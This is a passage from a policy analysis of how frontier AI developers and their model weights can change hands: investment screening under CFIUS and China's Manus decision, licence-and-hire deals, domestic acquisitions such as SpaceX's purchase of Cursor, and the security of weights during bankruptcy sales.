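The published decision was a single sentence without reasons, so lawyers have had to infer how China claimed authority over a Singapore company. Chambers points to the Foreign Investment Law, which covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly". It thinks officials treated Manus as one continuing project that had begun in China, and saw the move to Singapore as part of the transaction rather than the end of China's interest. Chambers calls this a plausible reconstruction, and no court will test it. O'Melveny, a law firm, draws a similar conclusion from the decision's reference to the Manus "project" rather than a named company.

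CFIUS could not easily do the same. If Tarn closed its American offices, moved its staff and weights to London, and sold itself to a Chinese company six months later, it would by then no longer be a US business. CFIUS would have to argue that the move was part of a scheme to evade review. Export controls would be the more obvious way to stop the weights from leaving, but no general control covers them.

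Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* reports that many observers expected Chinese officials to use export controls against the Manus deal. The Commerce Ministry had said in January that it would consider export rules, along with those on data and outbound investment. But according to Chambers, the most relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers some AI technologies only if they are specially designed for Chinese or minority languages. Manus sold its agent mainly abroad. Screening let officials stop the whole deal without proving that any particular technology was on a list.

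### What Meta could give back

The order came four months after the announcement, when Meta had already built Manus's technology into its products. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Benchmark and other investors had already received their money.

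By June, Meta had set up a data barrier with Manus and told its staff to stop using the product (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, Manus told certain users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December and asked them to back it up first. After resuming independent operations, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund participating (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

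The unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus returned the company, its product and its founders. Meta's engineers kept what they had learned from working with the Manus team for several months, and there is no public evidence that anyone outside Meta checked whether its systems still held Manus material. Chinese inspectors had no right to enter Meta's data centres. China did have commercial leverage, because Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from customers in China in 2024, mostly from advertisers who want to reach people abroad.

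The Manus case only partly shows what would happen with frontier weights, because Manus relied largely on other companies' models and had few secret weights to recover. If Meta had bought a Chinese laboratory with a closed frontier model, an order in April to delete the weights would have depended on Meta's word that it had complied.

### Keeping AI capability at home

Commentators disagree on how far the decision reaches. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks officials objected to losing Chinese technology, data and talent to an American rival, and that moving to Singapore will not free a company from Chinese review if its business remains Chinese in substance. Chambers adds that the decision protects the domestic AI industry and discourages other founders from building a product in China and selling it abroad. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* relays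 the view that the order was also a bargaining chip before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites analysts who say the approach targets no particular country or company. The decision is one sentence long and is consistent with all of these readings. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* describes it as the first public use of the mechanism, so there are no earlier public decisions to compare it with.

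Western governments also use screening to keep capability at home. Britain issued its order over Newport Wafer Fab partly because of the loss of chip-making ability, and the United States objected to Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm because research might decline. China went further by extending its screening to Manus after the company had already left. It may also have tried to keep the company's staff in China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave the country. Chambers notes that this was reportedly guidance rather than a formal ban, and that the Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of it.

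A state has a stronger case for blocking a foreign acquisition when the developer's skills matter more than its model weights. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so Meta can download those without buying a company, but that doesn't give it the team that would build the next model. Blocking the sale kept that team under Chinese influence, at least for now.

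The policy could also push talent away. A founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to hire and incorporate abroad from the beginning, before there is any Chinese project for officials to follow, because moving later, as Manus did, has become much riskier. Investors in Chinese AI companies also warned that such orders might scare off foreign money, and in April Bloomberg reported that China was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American investment.

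## Licensing deals, mass hiring and partnerships

China stopped Meta from buying Manus, but a company can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without buying it. Since 2024, large American technology companies have paid to license start-ups' technology and hired their founders and researchers at about the same time, in deals often called acqui-hires. The larger company takes no shares, and the start-up continues to operate, usually with fewer staff and a new chief executive.

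In the best-known cases both companies were American, so CFIUS had no foreign buyer to review, but a foreign company could sign the same kind of contract. Any regulators that examined the deals treated them as competition cases.

### Five licence-and-hire deals

The main source for the Inflection deal is a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). For the Groq deal, it is The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. The other companies announced their deals only in outline.

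| Deal | What the buyer licensed | Who moved | What stayed behind | Were weights included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | All the intellectual property relevant to Inflection's models and chatbots | Two co-founders and almost all the staff | Ownership of the technology and the chatbot Pi | Probably, though the CMA removed the list of items |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Adept's AI agent technology, its models and some datasets | The chief executive, other co-founders and part of the team | A smaller company selling agents | Probably, since the licence covered the models |
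| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | The company's existing language model technology | Both founders and some researchers | Most of the staff and the chatbot app | Not disclosed |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Some of Windsurf's technology for writing software | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | Most of the staff and the product, which the start-up Cognition bought within days | Not disclosed |
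| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Groq's chip technology | The chief executive, the chief operating officer and most engineers | A cloud computing business | No sign of it; Groq mainly makes chips |

All five licences were non-exclusive, so each start-up could keep using its technology and license it to others. Those rights are less useful if nobody is left to develop the technology. Inflection still owned everything it had invented but no longer employed most of the people who understood it, so Microsoft agreed to lend back some of them temporarily to give the new staff technical support.

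The payments also looked more like purchase prices than licence fees. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* reports estimates of $17 billion and $20 billion for Groq's licence and staff, more than twice the roughly $7 billion at which investors had last valued the whole company.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business. It said it had hired individuals on the open market, and that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting one. It also said it had no use for a second chatbot or another trademark. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, reasoning that a team with shared projects and working habits is worth more than the same people hired separately. It thought the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as a business even without the licence. It then cleared the deal because Inflection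 had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never before examined an acqui-hire of this kind.

American authorities have been slower. Groq did not file its agreement with Nvidia for antitrust review. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, the Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the announcement. The newspaper's sources thought the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq.

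### When a licence becomes an acquisition

CFIUS can review a foreign company's acquisition of part of a business, or of a set of assets, if the part or assets are themselves a US business that the buyer could control. A licence on its own doesn't meet that test. In a Treasury Department example, an American maker of armoured personnel carriers licenses important production technology to a foreign manufacturer, and CFIUS has no authority over the licence. If the foreign company instead contracts to take over the carrier business, with its factories, customer lists, technology and staff, CFIUS can review the deal.

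Other examples suggest that it takes little for assets to count as a business. A warehouse counts if it is sold with its staff, customer list, equipment and inventory software, but not if it is empty. An equipment maker that stopped production a week before the sale still counted, because the buyer also got its employees, know-how and customer relationships.

The table applies these examples to Tarn, the imaginary American developer, and a foreign company that wants its technology.

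| What the foreign company gets | Closest example in the regulation | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|---|
| A licence and a copy of the weights | The licence to make personnel carriers | No |
| Its own new American laboratory, with some researchers hired from Tarn | A foreign company builds a new plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs | No |
| A licence, the founders and nearly all the researchers, while Tarn keeps its name and customers | None | Unclear |
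| The weights, staff, customers and data centre contracts | The takeover of the whole carrier business | Yes |
| Control of a joint venture to which Tarn contributes its model business | A joint venture that receives a US business from its American partner | Yes |

The third row describes a deal like Inflection's, but with a foreign buyer. CFIUS could argue that Tarn's researchers, their know-how and the right to use the model make up a business that the buyer now controls. This argument would be strongest for a laboratory with no product yet, because its team and methods would be almost all it had. Opposing lawyers would point out that a company does not own its employees, who each signed a separate contract, and that Tarn's shareholders still control Tarn. They could also note that most examples of staff and technology making up a business include customers too.

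The British decision would help CFIUS only a little, because the CMA was applying a law that defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. The American rules require control of a US business, which must be an entity, and none of their examples treats a team and a licence as a US business.

CFIUS can also review an arrangement structured to evade its authority. If a foreign company offered to buy Tarn, learned that CFIUS would object, and then licensed the weights and hired the same people, that would be good evidence of evasion. A company that had planned a licence from the beginning would leave much less evidence, and it might have an ordinary commercial reason for preferring one, such as Microsoft's lack of interest in another chatbot.

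Some licensees already own shares in the developer. Microsoft, for example, had invested in Inflection before it hired the team. If the shareholder is foreign, new rights can make its existing stake reviewable, but receiving a copy of the model weights would probably not be enough unless the weights were subject to an export control.

Even where CFIUS has jurisdiction, it may act too late. If Tarn has no critical technology and no other reason to file, the parties can sign the licence and send the weights without notifying CFIUS. Reviews can take months even when a deal is public. Microsoft announced the Inflection deal on 19 March 2024, and the British decision came 169 days later. CFIUS could order a licensee to delete the weights and stop using them, but it could hardly order researchers to return to their old jobs.

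### Partnerships without a purchase

A developer can also hand over technology gradually, through a long partnership. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI since 2019, supplied much of its computing power and received a licence to its intellectual property. The CMA spent more than a year examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. It closed the inquiry on 5 March 2025 after finding no basis for a merger review, according to *CMA closes its merger inquiry into the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership* (Latham, 2025). Latham's firm advised Microsoft.

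Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* reports that the CMA considered the licence relevant, and that it was exclusive with some exceptions. The CMA also looked at computing power, where changes to the agreement had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. This could reduce Microsoft's ability to pressure OpenAI through its supply.

A foreign partner could gain the same position at Tarn without owning any shares. Suppose a state-owned cloud company supplied most of Tarn's computing power, ran its models for customers and held a broad licence to its technology. The supplier would have copies of the weights, and Tarn would find it hard to refuse its requests. CFIUS would probably have jurisdiction only if the contract let the supplier decide important matters at Tarn. Tarn's economic dependence alone would be weak evidence of that.

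CFIUS has more grounds to review a joint venture, as long as the American partner contributes enough to make up a US business. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, CFIUS cannot review a venture to which an American company contributes only land and equipment. It can if the company also contributes intellectual property and other intangible assets that complete a business. CFIUS might be unable to review a venture in which Tarn contributed one model file and some advice.

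### The power that Congress dropped

The original FIRRMA bill, introduced in Congress in November 2017, would have let CFIUS review joint ventures and other deals in which an American critical technology company gave a foreign partner intellectual property and help using it. The clause, quoted in Mondaq's *Revised CFIUS Bill Receives Unanimous Approval in House and Senate Committees*, exempted ordinary customer relationships.

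Worry about China prompted the bill. Senator John Cornyn, its author, argued that Chinese companies used joint ventures to obtain technology and know-how that CFIUS would not have let them buy, and then reproduced it at home. David Hanke's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Hanke worked on the bill as Cornyn's aide and later advised clients on CFIUS matters, so he is well informed but not neutral.

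According to Hanke, the drafters wrote the clause narrowly and in close coordination with the Treasury Department. American companies with large operations in China still opposed it. According to Mondaq, the opponents included General Electric and IBM, and they feared that CFIUS would gain broad power to block American companies' ventures abroad. In May 2018 the Senate Banking Committee replaced the clause with a new export control process for emerging and foundational technologies, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018).

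There was a reasonable argument for the change. American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* notes that the clause would have made CFIUS responsible for technology leaving the country as well as investment coming in. The Commerce Department already controlled exports, and its published controls tell every company in advance which technologies need a licence, whereas CFIUS would have decided on each partnership separately. Hanke adds that the companies preferred Commerce because it had generally worried far less about technology going to China.

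House negotiators then also removed a power the Senate's bill would have given CFIUS, to decide for itself which additional technologies were essential to national security. Under the final law, CFIUS depends on Commerce and other agencies to decide what counts as a critical technology.

The loss of both powers mattered more for AI developers than the loss of either one. The partnership clause applied only to companies with critical technology, so it would not cover Tarn by itself while Commerce has no general control on model weights. With both powers, CFIUS could have designated frontier models as critical technology and reviewed a deal in which Tarn licensed its weights to a foreign company and sent engineers to help. A licence without engineering help might still have escaped review, since the clause required both intellectual property and support. A team whose members resigned one by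 one might also have escaped review, because it would be hard to call their departures a contribution by Tarn.

Commerce was slow to use its new process. By September 2021, Hanke says, it had imposed no controls on foundational technologies and apparently only one unilateral control on an emerging technology, for software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geospatial images. It had added 36 other controls, most of them through international agreements that can take two or three years to reach. A frontier model may be out of date before such an agreement takes effect. In January 2025, Commerce moved faster by imposing a unilateral control on model weights, but it never enforced that control and has since removed it.

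### Export licences, foreign employees and trade secrets

Without a CFIUS review, export controls are the main legal obstacle to a foreign licence. They would be the best tool for a licence of weights alone if they covered weights. Because they currently do not, officials would have to rely on a letter to the developer, as they did with Anthropic, or on rules about particular users.

Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, including in conversation, as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. An employer may therefore have to keep files that contain controlled technology from some of its staff.

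No general rule stops a researcher from leaving for a job abroad, and an AI researcher who joined a commercial laboratory in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Beijing would usually need no permission. The nearest precedent is a rule on chips. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production at certain Chinese factories, even if they bring no American equipment or documents. Separate rules restrict work for foreign military intelligence.

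Trade secret law protects files better than it protects what employees know. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files on AI computing while secretly working with Chinese companies. Investigators could trace his uploads, but they would have had much more trouble tracing methods he remembered.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over a stolen secret, but a court cannot use the Act to stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions the court puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened theft, not merely on what the person knows. Courts in California, where most of the leading American developers are based, also refuse to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

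This protection depends on the owner's willingness to sue, so an acqui-hire can remove it. Inflection and its shareholders accepted money to waive any claims over Microsoft's hiring, and Microsoft told the CMA that the licence let its new employees use their know-how without the risk of litigation. If a foreign company bought the same waiver and licence from Tarn, hiring Tarn's staff and using their know-how would not be theft.

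A foreign company that hires Tarn's researchers without licensing its model does not get the current weights, because nobody can memorize two terabytes. It gets people who know the architecture, which training methods failed, and what they would try next. The CMA found that models become obsolete quickly without a team to develop them, so a competitor should usually want the team more than the weights. Someone who wants to misuse the current model needs only the weights and enough computing power to run it.

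### Proposals to screen these deals

The White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) says the administration will seek to limit foreign adversaries' access to American talent in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". It also calls for stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield investment, in which a foreign company starts a new operation instead of buying one. Morgan Lewis' *President Issues National Security Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) says both changes probably require action by Congress.

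Authority over greenfield investment would let CFIUS examine a Chinese company that opened a laboratory near Tarn and hired twenty of Tarn's researchers, but not one that offered them jobs in Singapore. The memorandum does not explain how the government would limit access to talent, and its list of adversaries omits most countries where a foreign licensee might be based.

Hanke would again let CFIUS choose technologies for itself, so that its jurisdiction no longer depended on narrow export controls. He also mentions a bill by Senator Thom Tillis that would have let Treasury designate a technology with the agreement of one other voting member of the committee, without creating any export control. Either change would make it easier to review a foreign investor's board seat at Tarn, but neither would cover a licence without shares unless Congress also revived something like the partnership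 clause.

A revived clause could be quite narrow, requiring a filing and clearance before a foreign company received the weights of a frontier model or paid a developer to waive its claims over departing staff. Few companies have such weights, so the number of cases should be small compared with the 347 filings CFIUS handled in 2025. The clause would have to drop the requirement for engineering support, since a capable licensee can run a model without it.

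Even a narrow rule could drive customers away, which is a serious objection to it. Developers sell access abroad through foreign cloud companies, and some customers insist on running a model on their own machines. If CFIUS took 45 days or more to clear each of these contracts, customers might choose a model whose weights anyone can download, possibly a Chinese one. Congress could reduce the delay by letting CFIUS approve a hosting company once, with security conditions, for all of a developer's later models.

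Labour mobility is the harder objection. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from rivals is an important part of a free labour market, and an Nvidia spokesman justified the Groq deal by citing the right of "inventors and workers to pursue their dreams". Both companies were defending their own deals, but the principle is sound. American laboratories also employ many foreign researchers, who might not come if the government could later decide where they worked.

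A rule on licences and waivers would largely avoid this problem because it would regulate what one company sells to another. The researchers could still resign, so a foreign company could skip the contract with Tarn and get the know-how by offering each of them a large salary. But Tarn would keep the only copy of its weights and could still sue anyone who left with its files.

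## Domestic and distressed buyers

If an American company that no foreigner controls bought Tarn, the imaginary developer, CFIUS would have no authority over the deal, however poor the buyer's computer security. The committee can act only when the buyer is a foreign person. Broadcom was still a Singapore company when it bid for Qualcomm, so Treasury could object that it would spend too little on Qualcomm's research. An American bidder with the same debts and plans would have needed antitrust approval but not the committee's.

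### SpaceX and Cursor

In August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the San Francisco start-up Anysphere. Cursor is not a frontier developer like Tarn. It had relied heavily on technology from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Associated Press article *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), though it was also training models. The deal still shows what officials look at when one American AI company buys another.

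The merger agreement in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) made closing depend on the end of the waiting period under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large mergers to antitrust officials, and on clearance under other competition laws. The conditions that applied to both companies required no other government approval. SpaceX left out the schedules that list further filings, so the companies may have made some that are not public.

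The agreement's section on AI, data privacy and security is one of the statements Cursor makes to SpaceX about itself. Such statements protect a buyer from a bad purchase. They don't show how the buyer will guard what it buys, and after closing, SpaceX owns the company that made them.

Regulators approved SpaceX's purchase of Cursor on schedule, and it closed 59 days after the agreement, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Before the closing, the companies announced a partnership in April to speed up model training with SpaceX's computing power and released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. A developer that trains on its future owner's machines may put its weights there long before the purchase closes.

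SpaceX may protect model weights very well, but antitrust officials had no reason to check. The British government could have taken more interest, because Cursor has a British subsidiary and British screening covers buyers of any nationality.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models whose weights anyone can download, and 18 million developers use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). A new owner cannot make published weights less secret, but customers also keep private models on the platform, so its owner is responsible for other companies' unpublished weights.

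The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", two people told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials are also examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. These questions concern competition, not how easily a thief could reach a customer's private model, and neither report suggests that Nvidia would guard one badly.

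Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, so the department could still seek conditions. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that American antitrust officials are again willing to settle cases in return for promises about a company's conduct. Nvidia's chief executive has already promised that customers will not need Nvidia chips to use Hugging Face, and a settlement could make that promise binding. Nvidia also competes with some of those customers, so a settlement could bar its staff from customers' private models, though hackers might still be able to steal the weights.

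### When a developer runs out of money

A developer in financial trouble has less choice of buyer. Its weights are an asset, like its patents, and may already be collateral for a loan. In an American bankruptcy, the company can sell its assets with the court's approval, free of most earlier claims. The judge normally approves the highest or otherwise best offer from a qualified bidder, usually one that can show it has the money and can complete the purchase quickly.

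Some failed start-ups never reach a bankruptcy court. In California, a company can hand everything it owns to a private person, who sells it to repay the creditors. This is called an assignment for the benefit of creditors. It can take only days, and generally no judge approves the buyer.

In FIRRMA, Congress made clear that CFIUS can review foreign acquisitions that arise from a bankruptcy or a default on debt. But it can do so only if the buyer acquires a business or a stake in one. If the staff and customers have left and the seller offers only the model file, the sale looks like the kind of software purchase that falls outside the committee's authority. The weights of a failed laboratory sold in pieces could therefore go abroad without a CFIUS review, even though the committee could have reviewed a sale of the whole company.

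An auction can also favour a bidder that neglects security. Suppose two companies each think Tarn's weights are worth $400 million. One plans to spend $25 million a year guarding them for four years, and the other plans to spend nothing. Ignoring interest, the first can't sensibly bid more than $300 million, while the second can bid up to $400 million. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the second company may lose its lead over competitors if the weights are stolen. But it would still have its own copy, and much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

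### A123, 23andMe and Stability AI

A123 Systems, a Massachusetts battery maker that had won a $249 million federal grant, filed for bankruptcy in October 2012. That December, Wanxiang, a Chinese car parts group, won the auction with a bid of about $257 million. Navitas Systems, an American company, bought A123's military and government business for $2.25 million. Several members of Congress objected to the sale to Wanxiang, but CFIUS cleared it in late January 2013, about fifteen weeks after the bankruptcy filing.

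Screening worked well in this bankruptcy because the parties told CFIUS about the deal and kept the most sensitive work out of it. An AI developer would find it hard to separate out its sensitive work in the same way, because one model may both write software for a bank and find flaws in military networks. Tarn could sell its defence contracts to an American company, but it could not remove the dangerous abilities from its model weights before selling them.

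The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Hackers had obtained information on nearly seven million of them in 2023. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. After another round of bidding, TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states had sued, arguing that the company could not sell the data without customers' consent. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, and the judge approved the sale in June.

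The court could look beyond the price partly because bankruptcy law has a rule for personal data. A company whose privacy policy forbids passing on customers' information generally cannot sell it in breach of that policy until the court has appointed an independent ombudsman, held a hearing and found no violation of other law. Bankruptcy law has no such rule for model weights. A judge could still consider a bidder's security when deciding which offer was best, but nobody would have a duty to raise the subject, and creditors would have a reason not to.

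Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, nearly failed without going through a bankruptcy court. By early 2024 it reportedly owed about $100 million to cloud providers and other suppliers. Its chief executive resigned in March, and researchers who had helped create its best-known model left to found a rival, Black Forest Labs. In June new investors put in a reported $80 million, and suppliers forgave much of the debt.

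Stability had published the weights of its main models, so a thief would have gained little by stealing them. A laboratory with closed weights would have been in much more danger during those months. Its researchers would have been leaving while it owed money to the companies whose machines held its files, and its managers would have had little power to refuse a rescuer's terms.

### The weights while the company is for sale

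The weights are probably at greatest risk before the new owner takes over. A company that cannot pay its bills cuts spending that brings in no revenue, and security is an obvious place to cut. The people who know where every copy is stored may be among the first to leave for other jobs. Bankruptcy law restricts retention bonuses for executives and other insiders, and a head of security may count as an insider.

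If nobody is left to read the access logs, a theft may go unnoticed. Former employees' passwords may still work because the person who used to cancel them has left. An outside security firm might stop monitoring the network over an unpaid bill.

Cloud companies hold other copies of the weights. A bankruptcy filing stops creditors from seizing the failed company's property without the court's permission, so a host could not keep the weights and sell them to cover its bill unless the court allowed it. The host could ask the court to let it end the contract, and somebody would then have to move the files or confirm that the host had deleted them. Leased servers pose a similar problem because the lessor will want its machines back and may not know what is on the disks. A customer with a licensed copy can generally keep using it, because bankruptcy law protects licensees if the failed company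 abandons the licence.

A company that hosts a developer's weights can also go bankrupt. The developer would still own the weights, but the machines storing them would be for sale, and the developer would have to persuade a host preoccupied with bankruptcy to erase them before the sale.

A lender may have a copy of the weights if the loan agreement required the developer to deposit one with a third party. More often it has only a legal claim, which lets it bid for them using the debt it is owed instead of cash. A bank that won the auction this way would probably want to resell the model quickly, and would have little experience of protecting it until then.

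Bidders also pose a risk. An auction works better when more companies examine the assets, so several rivals may see documents about Tarn's architecture, training data and suppliers, though only one will buy the company. A hostile bidder could take part just to read them. The court can require confidentiality agreements, and the seller can keep the weights out of the documents it shares, but the seller needs staff to enforce those limits.

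Destroying the weights is sometimes the safest outcome, and there is a small precedent for paying creditors to accept it. When the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000, regulators and states objected to the sale of its customer list. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The price would be much higher for a frontier model, but a government or a group of other developers could make the same kind of offer. Copies held by hosts and licensees would need separate agreements.

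### Which obligations survive a sale

Several other rules and promises might restrain a careless American buyer. Many depend on whether it buys the whole company or only the weights.

| Constraint | Buyer takes the whole company | Buyer takes only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions from merger review | Bind the buyer, but mainly protect competition | Same, if the purchase is large enough to review |
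| California's frontier AI law | Continues, and the buyer's revenue counts | Probably lapses unless the buyer also trains frontier models |
| Government contract | Continues with the same company | Passes to the buyer only with the government's consent |
| Company charter | Lasts until the new owner changes it | Stays with the seller |
| Published safety policy | Lasts until the new managers change it | Stays with the seller |

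Merger review happens early enough to stop a bad purchase, but the usual 30-day waiting period falls to 15 days for a bankruptcy sale unless officials ask for more information. Goodwin explains that deals combining a non-exclusive licence with hiring often need no filing, because the law covers purchases of shares, assets and similar interests.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a buyer to guard weights. It applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft. If a large company buys a small frontier laboratory, the parent's revenue can make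 the laboratory subject to these duties.

A small laboratory that fails on its own may never have been subject to the law's requirements. The law also applies to whoever trained the model, so a company that bought only the weights would probably not be covered. Even a covered buyer could write a weaker framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

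New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version that legislators passed in June 2025, anyone who acquired full rights to a frontier model took on the developer's responsibilities. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. A clause like the one in the 2025 version would close the gap in California's law for sales of weights alone.

HB 3506, a 2025 Illinois bill, would have required developers to hire outside auditors. Regular audits would be especially useful after a sale, because a new owner can keep the published security policy while dismissing the people who carried it out.

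Government contracts can set strict security terms, and an agency can end a contract if it distrusts a developer's new owner. But those terms usually protect the government's information and systems, so they may not cover every copy of a commercial model. A buyer that doesn't want government work can also let the contract expire.

A **charter** that puts safety ahead of profit may deter a buyer, but it does not bind one who acquires every share. Under the SpaceX agreement, an ordinary merger, Cursor's charter stayed in force "until further amended", but the old directors resigned and directors from SpaceX's merger subsidiary replaced them. A sole owner can replace the directors and amend the charter, so a clause about model security could disappear the same day. A charter works better if an independent body can block the sale, as long as that body keeps its power when the company is desperate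 for money.

A **safety policy** is even easier to change. Regulators may treat a company's broken promises to the public as deception, so a careless owner takes less legal risk by withdrawing the policy than by leaving it in place and ignoring it.

Suppliers can also act. OpenAI said in September that it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI competes with SpaceX, so this is weak evidence about SpaceX's conduct, but it shows that a company with a valuable model can react to a change of ownership faster than most regulators. Tarn could similarly protect weights on a host's machines with a contract requiring deletion if the host changed owners, though this would not protect Tarn from its own buyer.

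### Judging buyers by their security

One response to these gaps would be to screen buyers of any nationality on how well they could guard the weights. A theft does the same harm whether the owner is American or German. A security test would also be fairer to careful companies from allied countries, which may now face a long review while a careless American rival faces none.

In the United States, nobody can take over a nuclear plant's licence, even through bankruptcy, without the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which considers whether the new operator has the money and technical ability to run the plant safely. Officials could apply a similar rule to AI, using the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study, which rank defences by the strength of the attacker they can stop. A buyer would have to match the seller's level on the day of closing and maintain it afterwards. The minimum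 level would be higher for more dangerous models.

The nuclear comparison also points to the most serious objection. The commission can judge a new operator because every operator needs a licence, whether or not there has been a sale. Holding model weights requires no general federal licence. A test that applied only to sales would block a careless buyer but not an equally careless founder, and it might discourage a weak laboratory from selling to a company with better security. Minimum security rules for everyone who holds frontier weights, including buyers, would avoid both problems.

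Officials would also have to measure security accurately, and a buyer could tighten it for an inspection and relax it afterwards. CFIUS already visits only a minority of the companies it monitors in a typical year. A small specialist team could regularly inspect the few frontier developers, but hosts and customers with their own copies of the weights would add many more sites.

A strict test might leave only the largest technology companies able to buy a developer, which would conflict with the aims of merger control. A smaller buyer could pass the test by leaving the weights with an approved host, though this would give more power to the same few cloud companies.

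Political favouritism is also a risk. Security is technical enough that officials could use it to conceal improper motives, and a president could use the power to help one American company against another. Goodwin already advises companies with high-profile deals that people other than career staff and the heads of antitrust agencies may be involved in the decision. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but appeals would slow reviews.

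A security test would not replace CFIUS, because a hostile state's company might have excellent cybersecurity and pass easily.

Delay would do the most damage in a bankruptcy, because each week of review would cost the company money it did not have and more staff would leave. It is better to prepare while the developer can still pay. Nuclear operators, for example, must set money aside in advance to close their plants safely. A frontier developer could prepay for several months of security, keep a current list of every copy of its weights, and name an independent custodian to take charge if it became insolvent. The custodian could guard the weights while officials checked the bidders, and delete them if no bidder was suitable.

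Lenders would object to the last power because it could destroy their collateral, and they might charge more for loans. Young laboratories need every dollar for their next training run, and few would voluntarily lock money away in case they failed, so the duty would have to apply before a developer got into trouble.
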